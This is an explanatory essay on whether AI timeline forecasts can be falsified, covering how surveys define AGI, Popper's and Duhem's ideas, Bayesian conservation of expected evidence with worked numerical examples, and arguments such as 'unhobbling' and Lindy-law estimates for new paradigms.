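# The falsifiability of AI timeline forecasts, and how progress and failure are read as evidence

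## What does an AI timeline forecast claim, and what would refute it?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. For most forecasters, that level is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. AI researchers, company heads, professional forecasters and small research groups all publish timelines, and their dates differ by decades.

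Critics who think the early dates for AGI are wrong also say that some arguments for them are unfalsifiable, because proponents take better systems as evidence that AGI is close and failing systems as evidence of how much easy improvement remains. Arguments for a long timeline may have the same defect. To judge either complaint, we need to know what a timeline claims, and a year alone leaves most of that out.

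### Probabilities over dates

A full timeline forecast is a probability distribution over dates for a defined event. For each year, it gives the chance that the event will have happened by then. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, forecast when AI would be able to automate essentially all the human activities that speed up science and technology. He gave this more than a 10% chance of happening by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. The remaining probability, about a third, covers the chance that it happens after 2100 or never.

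The median date is the year in which the running total reaches 50%, and people often quote it alone. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2030 and 75% by the end of 2040. Her median is 2030, but she may give only a 15% chance that AGI arrives in that particular year. She also gives a 50% chance that 2030 will end without AGI, so she wouldn't consider that outcome unlikely. Reporting her forecast as "AGI in 2030" replaces it with a much stronger claim, which she thinks is probably false.

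As of mid-November 2026, published forecasts run from 2027 to past mid-century. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, think a "superhuman AI researcher" is likely in 2027. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows development. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger thezvi gives the superhuman researcher a somewhat under 50% chance of arriving in 2027. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects AGI within two to three years of October 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). At the late end, the median expert in an April and May survey named 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters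 Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the survey's panelists will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the expert medians are a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 0.8 gives unconditional chances of roughly 20%, 40% and 60%, which are approximate because medians of separate answers do not strictly multiply. An expert with those numbers would not reach an even chance of AGI until the late 2050s, so 2050 is a little too early as a summary of what the experts believe.

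The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 applies only if neither companies nor governments substantially slow AI development. If they do, the forecast is neither right nor wrong. Unless someone defines a substantial slowdown in advance, people can argue afterwards about whether the forecast still applied.

A list of medians also doesn't show how unsure each forecaster is. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the first report on the institute's panel, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that only about half of the variation in forecasts across all questions comes from disagreement between experts, and the rest comes from each expert's own uncertainty.

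### The event behind the date

Much of the spread in timeline forecasts comes from people forecasting different things. The clearest example is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of 2,778 researchers that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues conducted in October 2023. Some respondents gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others gave dates for the full automation of labour, when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The combined forecast reached a 50% probability in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for full automation.

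This gap is very odd. Occupations more or less consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, and full automation should come no later than HLMI or soon after it. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap. They point out that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. The labour question also came after questions about particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher) and a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about that occupation may well have led respondents to give later dates.

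AI Impacts, which runs these surveys, published a further round in September 2026, with answers from December 2024. Its main figures, in the last row, come from a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The earlier rows come from Grace and colleagues.

| Survey taken | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
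| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Both dates have moved closer since 2022 and the gap between them has narrowed, but it is still longer than most careers. The newest row comes from a survey with 1,580 respondents and a 10% response rate. The survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to in the venues AI Impacts samples from. The answers were also more than eighteen months old when they were published.

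The wording of a question can change the forecast even when the definition of HLMI stays the same. In the 2023 survey, half the respondents gave the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half gave the probability that it would exist by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The 50% point was 17 years away for the first group and 34 years away for the second.

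The term "AGI" is even looser. The Forecasting Research Institute told its panel to count a system as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In October 2026, the news outlet Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of them said AGI already exists. The sample is small, and its percentages aren't comparable with the institute's because the two definitions differ. Arguments over "AGI dates" have the same problem.

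Differences in definition do not explain all the disagreement between forecasts. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions. Their report, which language models mostly drafted under human direction for the research organisation RAND, also shows how easily a definition can change when a survey is described. It describes the full-automation date as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey's instructions were to consider feasibility and disregard adoption.

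### Popper's criterion and three ways to forecast AGI

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed the best-known test of whether a claim belongs to empirical science. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934, in English 1959) he wrote that "it must be possible for an empirical scientific system to be refuted by experience". By his test, "It will rain here tomorrow" is falsifiable because a dry day would contradict it, while "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" is not, because no weather could contradict it. A claim is falsifiable in this sense if it logically rules something out, whether or not it turns out to be true. Popper also noticed that a pure claim of existence, with no limit of place or time, is unfalsifiable because no finite search could exclude it, even though one discovery would establish it.

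"AGI is coming soon" can be confirmed but not refuted. The arrival of AGI would confirm it, but no year without AGI contradicts it, because "soon" can stretch. Hassabis used the word in October 2026, but he made the claim testable by giving a window of two to three years and defining AGI as human-level cognition across the full range of human abilities. He has also proposed a test in which a system is trained on what people knew up to 1911 to see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

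The forecast "AGI by the end of 2027" could be refuted at the start of 2028 if people agree on what counts as AGI. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of nine predictions for the coming year with "AGI 2027" but doesn't define AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will grade that prediction a year from now. More than a fifth of the researchers in the Cybernews survey would already mark it correct under that survey's wording, while someone applying the Forecasting Research Institute's criteria could reject the same systems. Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 raises a similar problem. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an outside researcher has to infer which kinds of work such a system could automate from descriptions by Anthropic's chief executive, and hopes that someone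 will correct any mistake.

"A 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, under these criteria" is no longer vague, but neither outcome would contradict it, since the forecaster gave a 30% chance to AGI arriving by then and a 70% chance to it not arriving. On a strict reading of Popper's criterion, the most careful of these claims is therefore unfalsifiable. Popper accepted that probability statements are not strictly falsifiable, and proposed that scientists agree to treat extremely improbable results as if the hypothesis had ruled them out. That works for a coin that someone can toss ten thousand times, but the first arrival of AGI will happen only once, if at all.

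### Losing credibility without being refuted

A probabilistic forecast can lose credibility, and Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, another gives it 3% under the same criteria, and an observer initially trusts them equally. The first forecaster has then given a probability of 0.70 to 2027 ending without AGI, and the second 0.97. If that happens, the observer's trust in the first forecaster falls only modestly, from 50% to 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.97), or about 42%. If AGI does arrive by then, that trust rises to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.03), or about 91%.

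If the forecast had been 90% instead of 30%, a year-end without AGI would cut the observer's trust from 50% to about 9%. A forecaster loses more trust for a miss the closer the probability was to 0% or 100%, but only a forecast of exactly 0% or 100% can be refuted outright. Philosophers call a loss of trust short of refutation disconfirmation, and scoring rules add it up over many questions.

A missed date counts against a forecaster only in proportion to the probability they gave it. If something forecast for 2027 doesn't happen, that is a strong objection to someone who said 90% and a weak one to someone who said 30%. A single distant event is also a poor test, and forecasts of nearer events with probabilities attached are better ones.

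The AI Futures Project supplied such a test in 2026, and its model did badly. In August its members published forecasts from a mathematical model of AI progress. Even the most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported that progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical pace. METR's researchers would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this implied a factor of 1.7. They concluded that the model had been wrong, although the result did not strictly refute it, since events with a 4% chance do happen.

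### Which premise failed?

It was harder to identify which part of the model was wrong. The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this problem in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). He argued that a physicist never tests a hypothesis in isolation, because she needs further premises to derive a prediction from it, including premises about her instruments, disturbing influences and other parts of physics. If the prediction fails, she learns that the hypothesis or at least one of the further premises is false, but not which. Philosophers call the further premises auxiliary assumptions and the difficulty the Duhem problem.

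Timeline forecasts depend heavily on auxiliary assumptions. The AI Futures Project, for example, forecasts the arrival of the automated coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather give up its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The original model estimated the arrival date from METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. This estimate assumes, at a minimum, that the horizon will keep growing in a certain way and that a particular horizon corresponds to an automated coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that nobody knows which horizon that is, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. If the horizon reaches the expected length and the company still needs its engineers, that observation is consistent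 both with a believer's claim that the threshold was set too low and the coder is one or two doublings away, and with a sceptic's claim that the whole approach has failed.

The technology writer Ramez Naam disputes a related premise, that horizons on benchmark tasks carry over to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues from data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI that horizons on real tasks are much shorter and, at OpenAI, grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts imply. If he is right, METR's curve could stay on trend for years without the automated coder arriving on schedule.

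In the November case, Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations, some of which would change the model's parameters and some its structure, and could not settle on one. The measurement may also be wrong. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Outsiders cannot check how good the estimate is, so someone attached to the August model could keep it and blame METR's number without contradicting anything public. In this case progress was faster than predicted, but a sceptic whose predicted plateau fails to appear could defend the prediction in the same ways.

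Popper knew that anyone can rescue a theory by adjusting its auxiliary assumptions, so he proposed a rule that an adjustment is acceptable only if it makes the theory easier to test. A forecaster can follow this rule by writing down the auxiliary assumptions beforehand and replacing one only if the replacement yields a new prediction that could fail. Saying "the benchmark was misleading" is not enough unless the forecaster adds a prediction such as "on this other measure the figure will pass 2 by June."

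## Can progress and failure both be evidence that AGI is near?

Evidence makes a probabilistic forecast more or less credible, so the complaint that some arguments for early AGI count any result as support needs to be stated in terms of probability. Let H be the claim that AGI will arrive by a stated date, such as the end of 2030, and let E be the observation that the next leading AI system passes a particular test. The charge is that some proponents raise their probability for H whether they see E or not-E. Anyone who reasons this way could raise the probability without running the test.

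Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches, described the same pattern in 1631. An evil life was taken as proof that an accused woman was guilty, and so was a good life, because witches were said to pretend to be virtuous. Fear in prison also counted as proof, and so did a lack of fear. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky retells this in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) and points out that someone following a single case would hear only half of the argument. Spee could see both halves because he had heard so many cases.

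### Why the two updates must balance

The pattern breaks the rules of probability, and the proof is short. If H is true, it is true either together with E or together with not-E, so its probability is the sum of two parts:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

The probability that H and E are both true equals the probability of E times the probability of H given E, written P(H|E). Doing the same for not-E gives:

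P(H) = P(E) × P(H|E) + P(not-E) × P(H|not-E)

Since P(E) and P(not-E) sum to 1, the right-hand side is a weighted average of P(H|E) and P(H|not-E), the two probabilities the forecaster might hold after the test. The average, P(H), must lie between them, so if a pass raises the probability of near-term AGI, a failure must lower it. The only exception is a test whose result the forecaster already knows for certain, which shouldn't change her probability at all.

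Yudkowsky gave the name "conservation of expected evidence" to the theorem that today's probability equals the average of the probabilities one expects to hold after seeing the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Bayesian theories of confirmation calls the same result "Complementary Evidence" and illustrates it with a case from Dawes (2001). A forensic psychiatrist takes a child's report of abuse as evidence that the father is guilty, but would also have taken the lack of a report as evidence of guilt, on the theory that violence had frightened the child into silence. Dawes considered such "heads I win, tails you lose" judgments inconsistent, and the theorem implies that they are.

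The theorem constrains coherent probabilities, and people's actual opinions can easily violate it. Suppose a forecaster gives near-term AGI a 30% chance, sees a 59% chance that the next system will pass, and expects to move to 41% after a pass and 35% after a failure. Both moves are upward, so her numbers are inconsistent, but the error may be in the 30%. If she trusts the other numbers, her probability today should be their weighted average, about 39%, and a failure would then lower it to 35%. The Alignment Forum's entry on the theorem likewise advises people who can anticipate moving in a particular direction to move now.

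Writing about AI timelines, Yudkowsky said that people who know none of the specifics of a subject should be able to work out which way their views would move if they learned some. *Understanding Eliezer's "Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction"* (2022) calls such remarks confusing. They seem to conflict with his own theorem, but they are consistent with it if he means that people who can predict the direction of their updates have not yet thought hard enough about their starting probability. Someone who left that probability unchanged and kept updating upward from it would violate the theorem.

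### How far each result can move a forecast

The two updates must point in opposite directions, but they need not be the same size. Take a forecaster with P(H) = 0.30 who thinks the next system has an 80% chance of passing the test if AGI is near and a 50% chance if it is not. The overall chance of a pass is 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.59. Bayes' rule then gives her probability after each result:

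P(H|E) = 0.24 / 0.59 ≈ 0.41

P(H|not-E) = 0.06 / 0.41 ≈ 0.15

Weighted by the chances of a pass and a failure, these probabilities average to her starting probability: 0.59 × 0.407 + 0.41 × 0.146 ≈ 0.30.

A failure changes her estimate by about 15 points and a pass by about 11. The theorem determines the ratio between these changes. If D1 is the change after a pass and D2 the change after a failure, then D1 × P(E) = −D2 × P(not-E). The less likely result therefore always produces the larger change, in exact proportion to the odds. Here a pass is about 1.4 times as likely as a failure, so a failure changes her estimate about 1.4 times as much.

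The difference grows when everyone expects a pass. If the chances of a pass are 95% with AGI near and 85% without, a pass raises her probability only from 30% to 32%, while a failure lowers it to 12.5%. She has an 88% chance of revising upwards, and she knows this before the test. This is coherent, although it is easy to misread the theorem as forbidding her to predict the direction of her next update. People misread the theorem often enough that Abram Demski wrote *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2019) about the problem, drawing partly on his own errors. Raising her probability slightly after several successes in a row is therefore no sign of bias, and a critic would need to see how she responds to a failure before accusing her of it.

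Whether an observation should raise or lower the probability that AGI is near depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the observation is if AGI is near divided by how probable it is if AGI is not near. A ratio above 1 raises the probability and a ratio below 1 lowers it. If near-term AGI would make a result likely, but the result is just as likely without it, the ratio is 1 and the forecast should not change.

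### The chess argument

Success and failure at the same task can be unequal evidence about whether AGI is near, as a debate among effective altruists illustrates. Their movement tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and it spends heavily on AI safety. In *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard urged the movement to rethink its belief in imminent AGI. In the comments, Bouchard argued that it would be strong evidence against imminent AGI if computers could not play competent chess, but that their ability to do so, which IBM's Deep Blue had in 1996, is not strong evidence for it.

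This reasoning is sound because a machine with general intelligence could surely learn chess, so an inability to play would nearly rule out general intelligence. But a program built only for chess can also play well, so good play doesn't settle the question. As an invented example, suppose the chance of passing a test is 99% if AGI is near and 60% if it is not. The table compares this case with the two earlier ones, each starting from a 30% chance that AGI is near.

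| Type of test | Chance of a pass if AGI is near | Chance of a pass if it is not | Probability of near-term AGI after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain result | 80% | 50% | 41% | 15% |
| Pass widely expected | 95% | 85% | 32% | 12.5% |
| Chess | 99% | 60% | 41% | 1% |

The 60% figure for chess partly reflects hindsight. Someone in 1960 who thought that only a general intelligence could play at Deep Blue's level might have given a machine without it a 5% chance of doing so. For that person, seeing Deep Blue play would have raised the probability of near-term AGI from 30% to 89%. They would have reasoned correctly from a mistaken belief about chess. Much of today's disagreement over whether a new result matters is likewise about how likely a system far from AGI would be to achieve it.

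Bouchard applied the same asymmetry to the stock market. High valuations of AI companies are weak evidence for AGI, because investors seem to be paying for better office software and customer service, whereas a crash would be a strong sign that optimism about AI was misplaced. But Bouchard also thinks that there is very probably a bubble and that it will eventually pop, which fits awkwardly with this asymmetry. If a crash within five years has an 80% chance and would cut the probability of near-term AGI from 30% to 20%, then five years without one would have to raise it to 70%. Only people who don't expect a crash can treat one as strong evidence against near-term AGI and its absence as weak evidence for it, and they may well be the readers Bouchard had in mind.

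The same issue arises with a more recent test, ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy and that its makers meant as a low bar for AI. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* cites poor scores on it as a reason to doubt near-term AGI. Leading systems now score high on the original version. Anyone who would have considered near-term AGI less likely after another year of poor scores has to consider it more likely after high ones. The increase may be small, as with chess, but only if they already expected systems to score well soon.

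### Cases that look like the fallacy

Progress and failure can both appear in an honest argument for near-term AGI, most obviously when they concern different tasks, because passing one test and failing another are separate observations, not an outcome and its negation. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that AI systems' time horizon is about twenty times longer on software tasks whose results are easy to check than on METR's set of tasks. Its author had expected it to be only about four times longer. With a gap that wide, the same system can be impressive on one set of tasks and mediocre on the other, and a forecaster has to weigh both results.

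Two tests can illustrate this. Test A is the first test from above, with its 80% and 50% chances of a pass. Test B is harder, and a system has a 30% chance of passing it if AGI is near and a 20% chance if it is not. The example assumes that if we already knew whether AGI was near, the result of one test would not change the chance of passing the other.

| Result | Chance of this result | Probability of near-term AGI afterwards |
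|---|---|---|
| Passes A and B | 14% | 51% |
| Passes A, fails B | 45% | 37.5% |
| Fails A, passes B | 9% | 20% |
| Fails A and B | 32% | 13% |

The most likely outcome, a pass on A and a failure on B, raises the forecast from 30% to 37.5%. The failure still counts against near-term AGI, since the pass on A alone would have raised the forecast to 41%. The four updated forecasts, weighted by the chance of each outcome, again average 30%, so a forecaster who treated all four outcomes as evidence for near-term AGI would be committing the fallacy.

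A failure can also be evidence that AGI is near if the score is better than expected, so a forecaster who sees the score should use it, not just whether the system passed. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI is near. If it is near, the next system has a 10% chance of a low score, 50% of a middling one and 40% of a high one. Otherwise, the chances are 50%, 40% and 10%. Only a high score counts as a pass. If the forecaster learns only that the system failed, the forecast should fall to 22%. If they learn that it got a middling score, the forecast should rise to 35%, because this rules out a low score, which would have cut the forecast to 8%. Similarly, an impressive result can lengthen a timeline if the forecaster had expected a better one. Forecasters need to set the cut-offs beforehand, because once they know the score, they can describe almost any result as better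 than expected.

The two halves of the supposed fallacy sometimes come from different people. One participant in the discussion of Bouchard's post distinguished effective altruists who firmly believe that AGI is imminent from those who think a small chance of it is enough to justify the work. People in the first group may cite each new success as evidence. People in the second may be unmoved by failures, because a drop in the probability from 20% to 10% would not change what they think is worth doing. An outsider who treats the movement as a single speaker will hear that success proves the case and failure doesn't matter, though nobody has necessarily said both. The claim that failure doesn't matter is also about priorities, not evidence. A critic who combines remarks by several speakers can therefore see a double standard that isn't there, unlike the real one Spee found by listening to many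 cases.

A forecaster who starts out confident may also remain so after a failure. With a prior of 90% and the same test A, a pass raises her forecast to 94% and a failure lowers it to 78%. She can truthfully say after either result that AGI is probably near, so a listener may think she counted the failure in her favour. Philosophers distinguish two senses of "confirm", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls firmness and relevance. Firmness means that a hypothesis is probable given the evidence, and relevance means that the evidence made it more probable than before. A hypothesis can be firm given either E or not-E, but E and not-E cannot both raise its probability. To check whether she counted a result in her favour, a listener can ask what her probability was before it.

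Confusing compatibility with support is a more serious error. An observation is compatible with near-term AGI if it could happen when AGI is near, but it supports near-term AGI only if it is more likely when AGI is near than when it isn't. In the first worked example, the system had a 20% chance of failing even if AGI was near, so failure was compatible with H, but it still halved the probability of H.

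For example, Bouchard cited a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI experts thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that current approaches would lead to AGI. One reader of his post replied that most of the experts could easily still see at least a 10% chance. Another agreed that this was possible but pointed out that the survey "does not establish" it, and a third noted that people attach very different percentages to the word "unlikely". The first reply shows that the survey doesn't refute near-term AGI. For the survey to count as support, such a result would have to be more likely if AGI is near than if it isn't, and the reply gives no reason to think so.

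*Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* properly compares events with what short timelines would have led one to expect. It treats the fact that AGI is not visibly reshaping the world as evidence for longer timelines, and METR's finding about time horizons as one of the few recent updates towards shorter ones. Anyone following a long forecast should expect to move in both directions on different evidence.

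A failure is hardest to judge when engineers can look for its cause. Suppose the system fails test A, which lowers the forecast from 30% to about 15%. If engineers then find a trivial cause, such as a badly formatted input, the forecast should recover. It can end up above 30% if everything else about the attempt was impressive. But the investigation is itself a test, so the same theorem applies to it. If there is a one-in-five chance that the engineers find a trivial cause, and finding one would raise the forecast to 40%, then finding none has to lower it from 15% to about 9%.

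An argument from "easy improvements" can go wrong here. If a forecaster finds an easy explanation for every failure, she should have expected to find one this time, so finding it should barely change her forecast, which stays near 15%. Bouchard fears that if the bubble pops, believers will offer such an explanation, for example that AI companies held their systems back for safety. Fixing the supposed cause and running the test again can usually settle whether an explanation of this kind is true, and a forecaster who believes it should be willing to say how much a second failure would lower her forecast.

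### Asking before the result is known

These cases are easier to judge if the forecaster has said, before the result is known, which outcome would lower their probability that AGI is near, and by how much. Bouchard, for example, asked another participant how likely the bubble was to pop within about five years and how that would affect their belief in near-term AGI. Writing the answer down helps because people find it hard to remember afterwards how likely a result seemed.

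The answers can also be checked against each other. A forecaster's present probability and the two probabilities she would hold after a pass and after a failure together imply how likely she thinks a pass is:

P(E) = (P(H) − P(H|not-E)) / (P(H|E) − P(H|not-E))

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that AGI is near at 30%, and says she would raise it to 40% if a system passed a test and lower it to 28% if it failed. These numbers are consistent only if she gives the system a one in six chance of passing. If she has been telling people that it is almost sure to pass, at least one of her estimates is wrong. If she thought a pass was 90% likely, a pass could raise her estimate to 33% at most, and only if a failure would lower it to zero. The same limit applies to a sceptic who starts at 30% and is 90% sure that the system will fail. A failure could lower the sceptic's estimate no further than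 22%, and that far only if the sceptic would have treated a pass as proof that AGI was near.

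## Which arguments expect AGI soon even if today's systems fall short?

A failure by today's systems must lower the probability that AGI is near, but the drop can be small if the forecaster has good reason to think the failure won't last. People who expect AGI soon argue that engineers may remove whatever limits today's systems, that researchers may find a better method, or that progress may speed up so much that the remaining work takes little time. They also argue that a lack of clear signs may be only weak evidence against AGI being near, because people would probably dispute the signs until it arrived. Critics who call short timelines unfalsifiable usually mean one of these arguments.

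### Removable limits

Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" in his essay *Situational Awareness*. In his view, OpenAI's models had gone from the level of a preschooler (GPT-2) to that of a smart high-school student (GPT-4) in four years, and he extended the trends behind that jump. The computing power used in training was growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms had about the same effect as another threefold increase. Multiplied together, these gains come to about tenfold a year, or about 10,000-fold over four years.

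He called the remaining trend "unhobbling". The premise is that a model gains a lot of ability in training but can't use much of it because of simple defects in how people set it up and run it. A person who had to answer every question immediately, without notes or a calculator, would also look less able than they are. If engineers can fix the defects with fairly simple changes, a system's failures this year are a poor guide to what a similar system will do next year.

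The argument is strongest when its proponents name the limits in advance. In the essay's first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), Aschenbrenner named limits in long-term memory, tool use and test-time compute, which is the computing power a model uses while it answers. More test-time compute lets the model reason for longer.

Within months of Aschenbrenner's essay, OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, which used test-time compute (extra computing while answering). The blogger Scott Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), dates a bend in the growth of AI time horizons to around 2024 and connects it with this change. One reader of Aschenbrenner's essay had thought the step from chatbot to agent was much harder than he made it sound. In December 2024, after OpenAI announced its o3 model, the reader added a note conceding that test-time compute did seem to produce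 reasoning.

AI systems can now use tools too. Coding agents run programs, read the error messages and try again. Without this, they could not do the very long software tasks that Redwood Research described.

Progress on memory has been slower. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* describes add-on memory systems that already work in limited form, but its author knew of no agent with the long-term memory the essay discusses. Another writer complained that AI systems learned his preferences during a session and lost them when it ended. His coding agent would also undo an improvement they had worked out together, because its summary of the session omitted the reason for the change. The models' weights (the numbers they learn in training) stay fixed after training, so the models can't learn on the job as a new employee does.

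Aschenbrenner therefore named the right things to watch, and large gains followed when engineers dealt with two of them. The gains support his premise that existing systems had more ability than they could use. They support his conclusion less strongly, because they don't show that memory is the last thing missing, and his date of 2027 is still untested.

The main objection is that the list of limits can grow. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, a post from around the launch of GPT-5, lists memory and continuous learning as missing functions and "judgement" and "insight" as possible ones, but its writer admits to not knowing what is missing. If each fix reveals another defect, someone can claim indefinitely that AGI needs only one more fix.

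A participant in an online debate about AGI suggested that this habit comes from people imagining themselves without some faculty, such as feedback from the outside world, and noticing how much better they would think once they got it back. They then assume that a language model would gain as much from the same addition. But the model may lack the other abilities that let a person make use of feedback.

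His opponent replied that memory and continual learning account for nearly all of the gap. On this view, people who work longer on a hard problem tend to succeed more often because they keep what they learn from each attempt, whereas language models stop making progress and repeat themselves. The first participant thought this was no better than arguing that any computer should be able to think because neurons are a kind of computer.

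Engineers could settle much of this by experiment. If memory is the limit, good memory should help most with work that new employees get better at over weeks, and help little with tasks that take an hour. A forecaster might think there is a 50% chance that memory is the last serious limit. She gives systems with good memory a 90% chance of matching skilled employees within two years if it is, and a 20% chance if it isn't. If two years pass without that result, her 50% should fall to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or about 11%. A believer who adds "judgement" to the list of limits and keeps the old date has not made this update.

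Aschenbrenner also acknowledged that AI companies might run short of training data and need new algorithms to get around the shortage. If progress stalled for that reason, it would count against his date even if engineers removed every form of hobbling he named.

### How soon would a new paradigm come?

Some sceptics hold that large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT and its competitors, can never become AGI. Many people conclude that AGI must then be far away, because it would need a new paradigm. Alexander disputes this inference in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He grants for the sake of argument that LLMs will never become AGI, and asks how new the paradigm would have to be.

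According to Alexander, two of the best-known sceptics still see a role for deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Yann LeCun thinks the first AGI may come from deep learning, though not from LLMs, and Gary Marcus expects it to combine ideas from deep learning with something else. If so, the missing advance might be about as big as the transformer, the 2017 network design behind LLMs, or at most as big as deep learning itself, which Alexander dates to 2010.

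To estimate the wait, he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. The rule follows from an assumption of ignorance. Suppose that *a* years have passed since the last big advance and the next one is T years away. If we have no idea whether we are near the beginning or the end of this interval, the fraction that has already passed, a / (a + T), is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. T is longer than some number of years t exactly when this fraction is smaller than a / (a + t). Therefore:

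P(T > t) = a / (a + t)

This probability is 1/2 when t = a, so the median wait is a. It is 3/4 when t = a/3, so the 25th percentile is a/3. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the median wait for an equally big advance is nine more years and the 25th percentile is three. Deep learning was sixteen years old, so the corresponding waits are sixteen years and a little over five. Alexander concludes that even someone who insists on a new paradigm should give it a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years, about as soon as people who believe in LLMs expect AGI.

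The same formula gives a 25% chance that the wait exceeds 27 years and a 10% chance that it exceeds 81 years, so someone could quote those figures just as fairly to make AGI sound distant.

The estimate gets longer as time passes without success. The table shows the formula's results for the transformer, assuming no comparable advance has come by the year in the first column.

| Still no new paradigm in | Age of the transformer | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
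|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 9 years | 2029 | 2035 | 2053 |
| 2029 | 12 years | 2033 | 2041 | 2065 |
| 2035 | 18 years | 2041 | 2053 | 2089 |

Every year that passes without a new paradigm moves the median date two years later. Bayes' rule gives the same dates, since a forecaster who starts in 2026 and sees no new paradigm by 2029 arrives at the formula for an age of twelve years. Under the Lindy argument, failure therefore lowers the chance of a breakthrough within the next three years, but slowly, from 25% in 2026 to 20% in 2029 and 14% in 2035. An observer who hears only "it could be three or four years away" each time may well think the forecast hasn't changed.

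The formula's result also depends heavily on which breakthrough one counts from. Alexander's list of landmarks has the multilayer perceptron, an early neural network, in 1967 and nothing more until deep learning in 2010. Someone applying the formula in 1970 would have given only a 7% chance that the next landmark would take until 2010 or later. The list also includes chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and test-time compute in 2024. If advances of that size are enough, the median wait from now is four years counting from 2022, or two counting from 2024. The day after any breakthrough, the formula implies that another is due almost at once. It is a reasonable way to get an estimate from almost no information, but the estimate isn't very reliable.

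A larger problem is that a new paradigm might not be enough for AGI. The calculation estimates the time until an advance as important as the transformer, and Alexander grants for the sake of argument that the transformer was not enough. If half of such advances would be enough, the 25% chance by 2029 falls to about 12.5%, and allowing for the time it takes to turn the idea into a working system would lower it further.

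Alexander argues that a new paradigm could produce results faster than the transformer did, because AI companies spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and they now have the computers. He also considers the objection that the easy discoveries come first, which would make the next paradigm harder to find than the last. He says that in most fields growing numbers of researchers roughly cancel this effect, and that the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast. He therefore treats the Lindy figures as an upper bound on the wait. These are fair reasons to expect a shorter wait than we would from ignorance alone, but they don't show that one more paradigm is enough.

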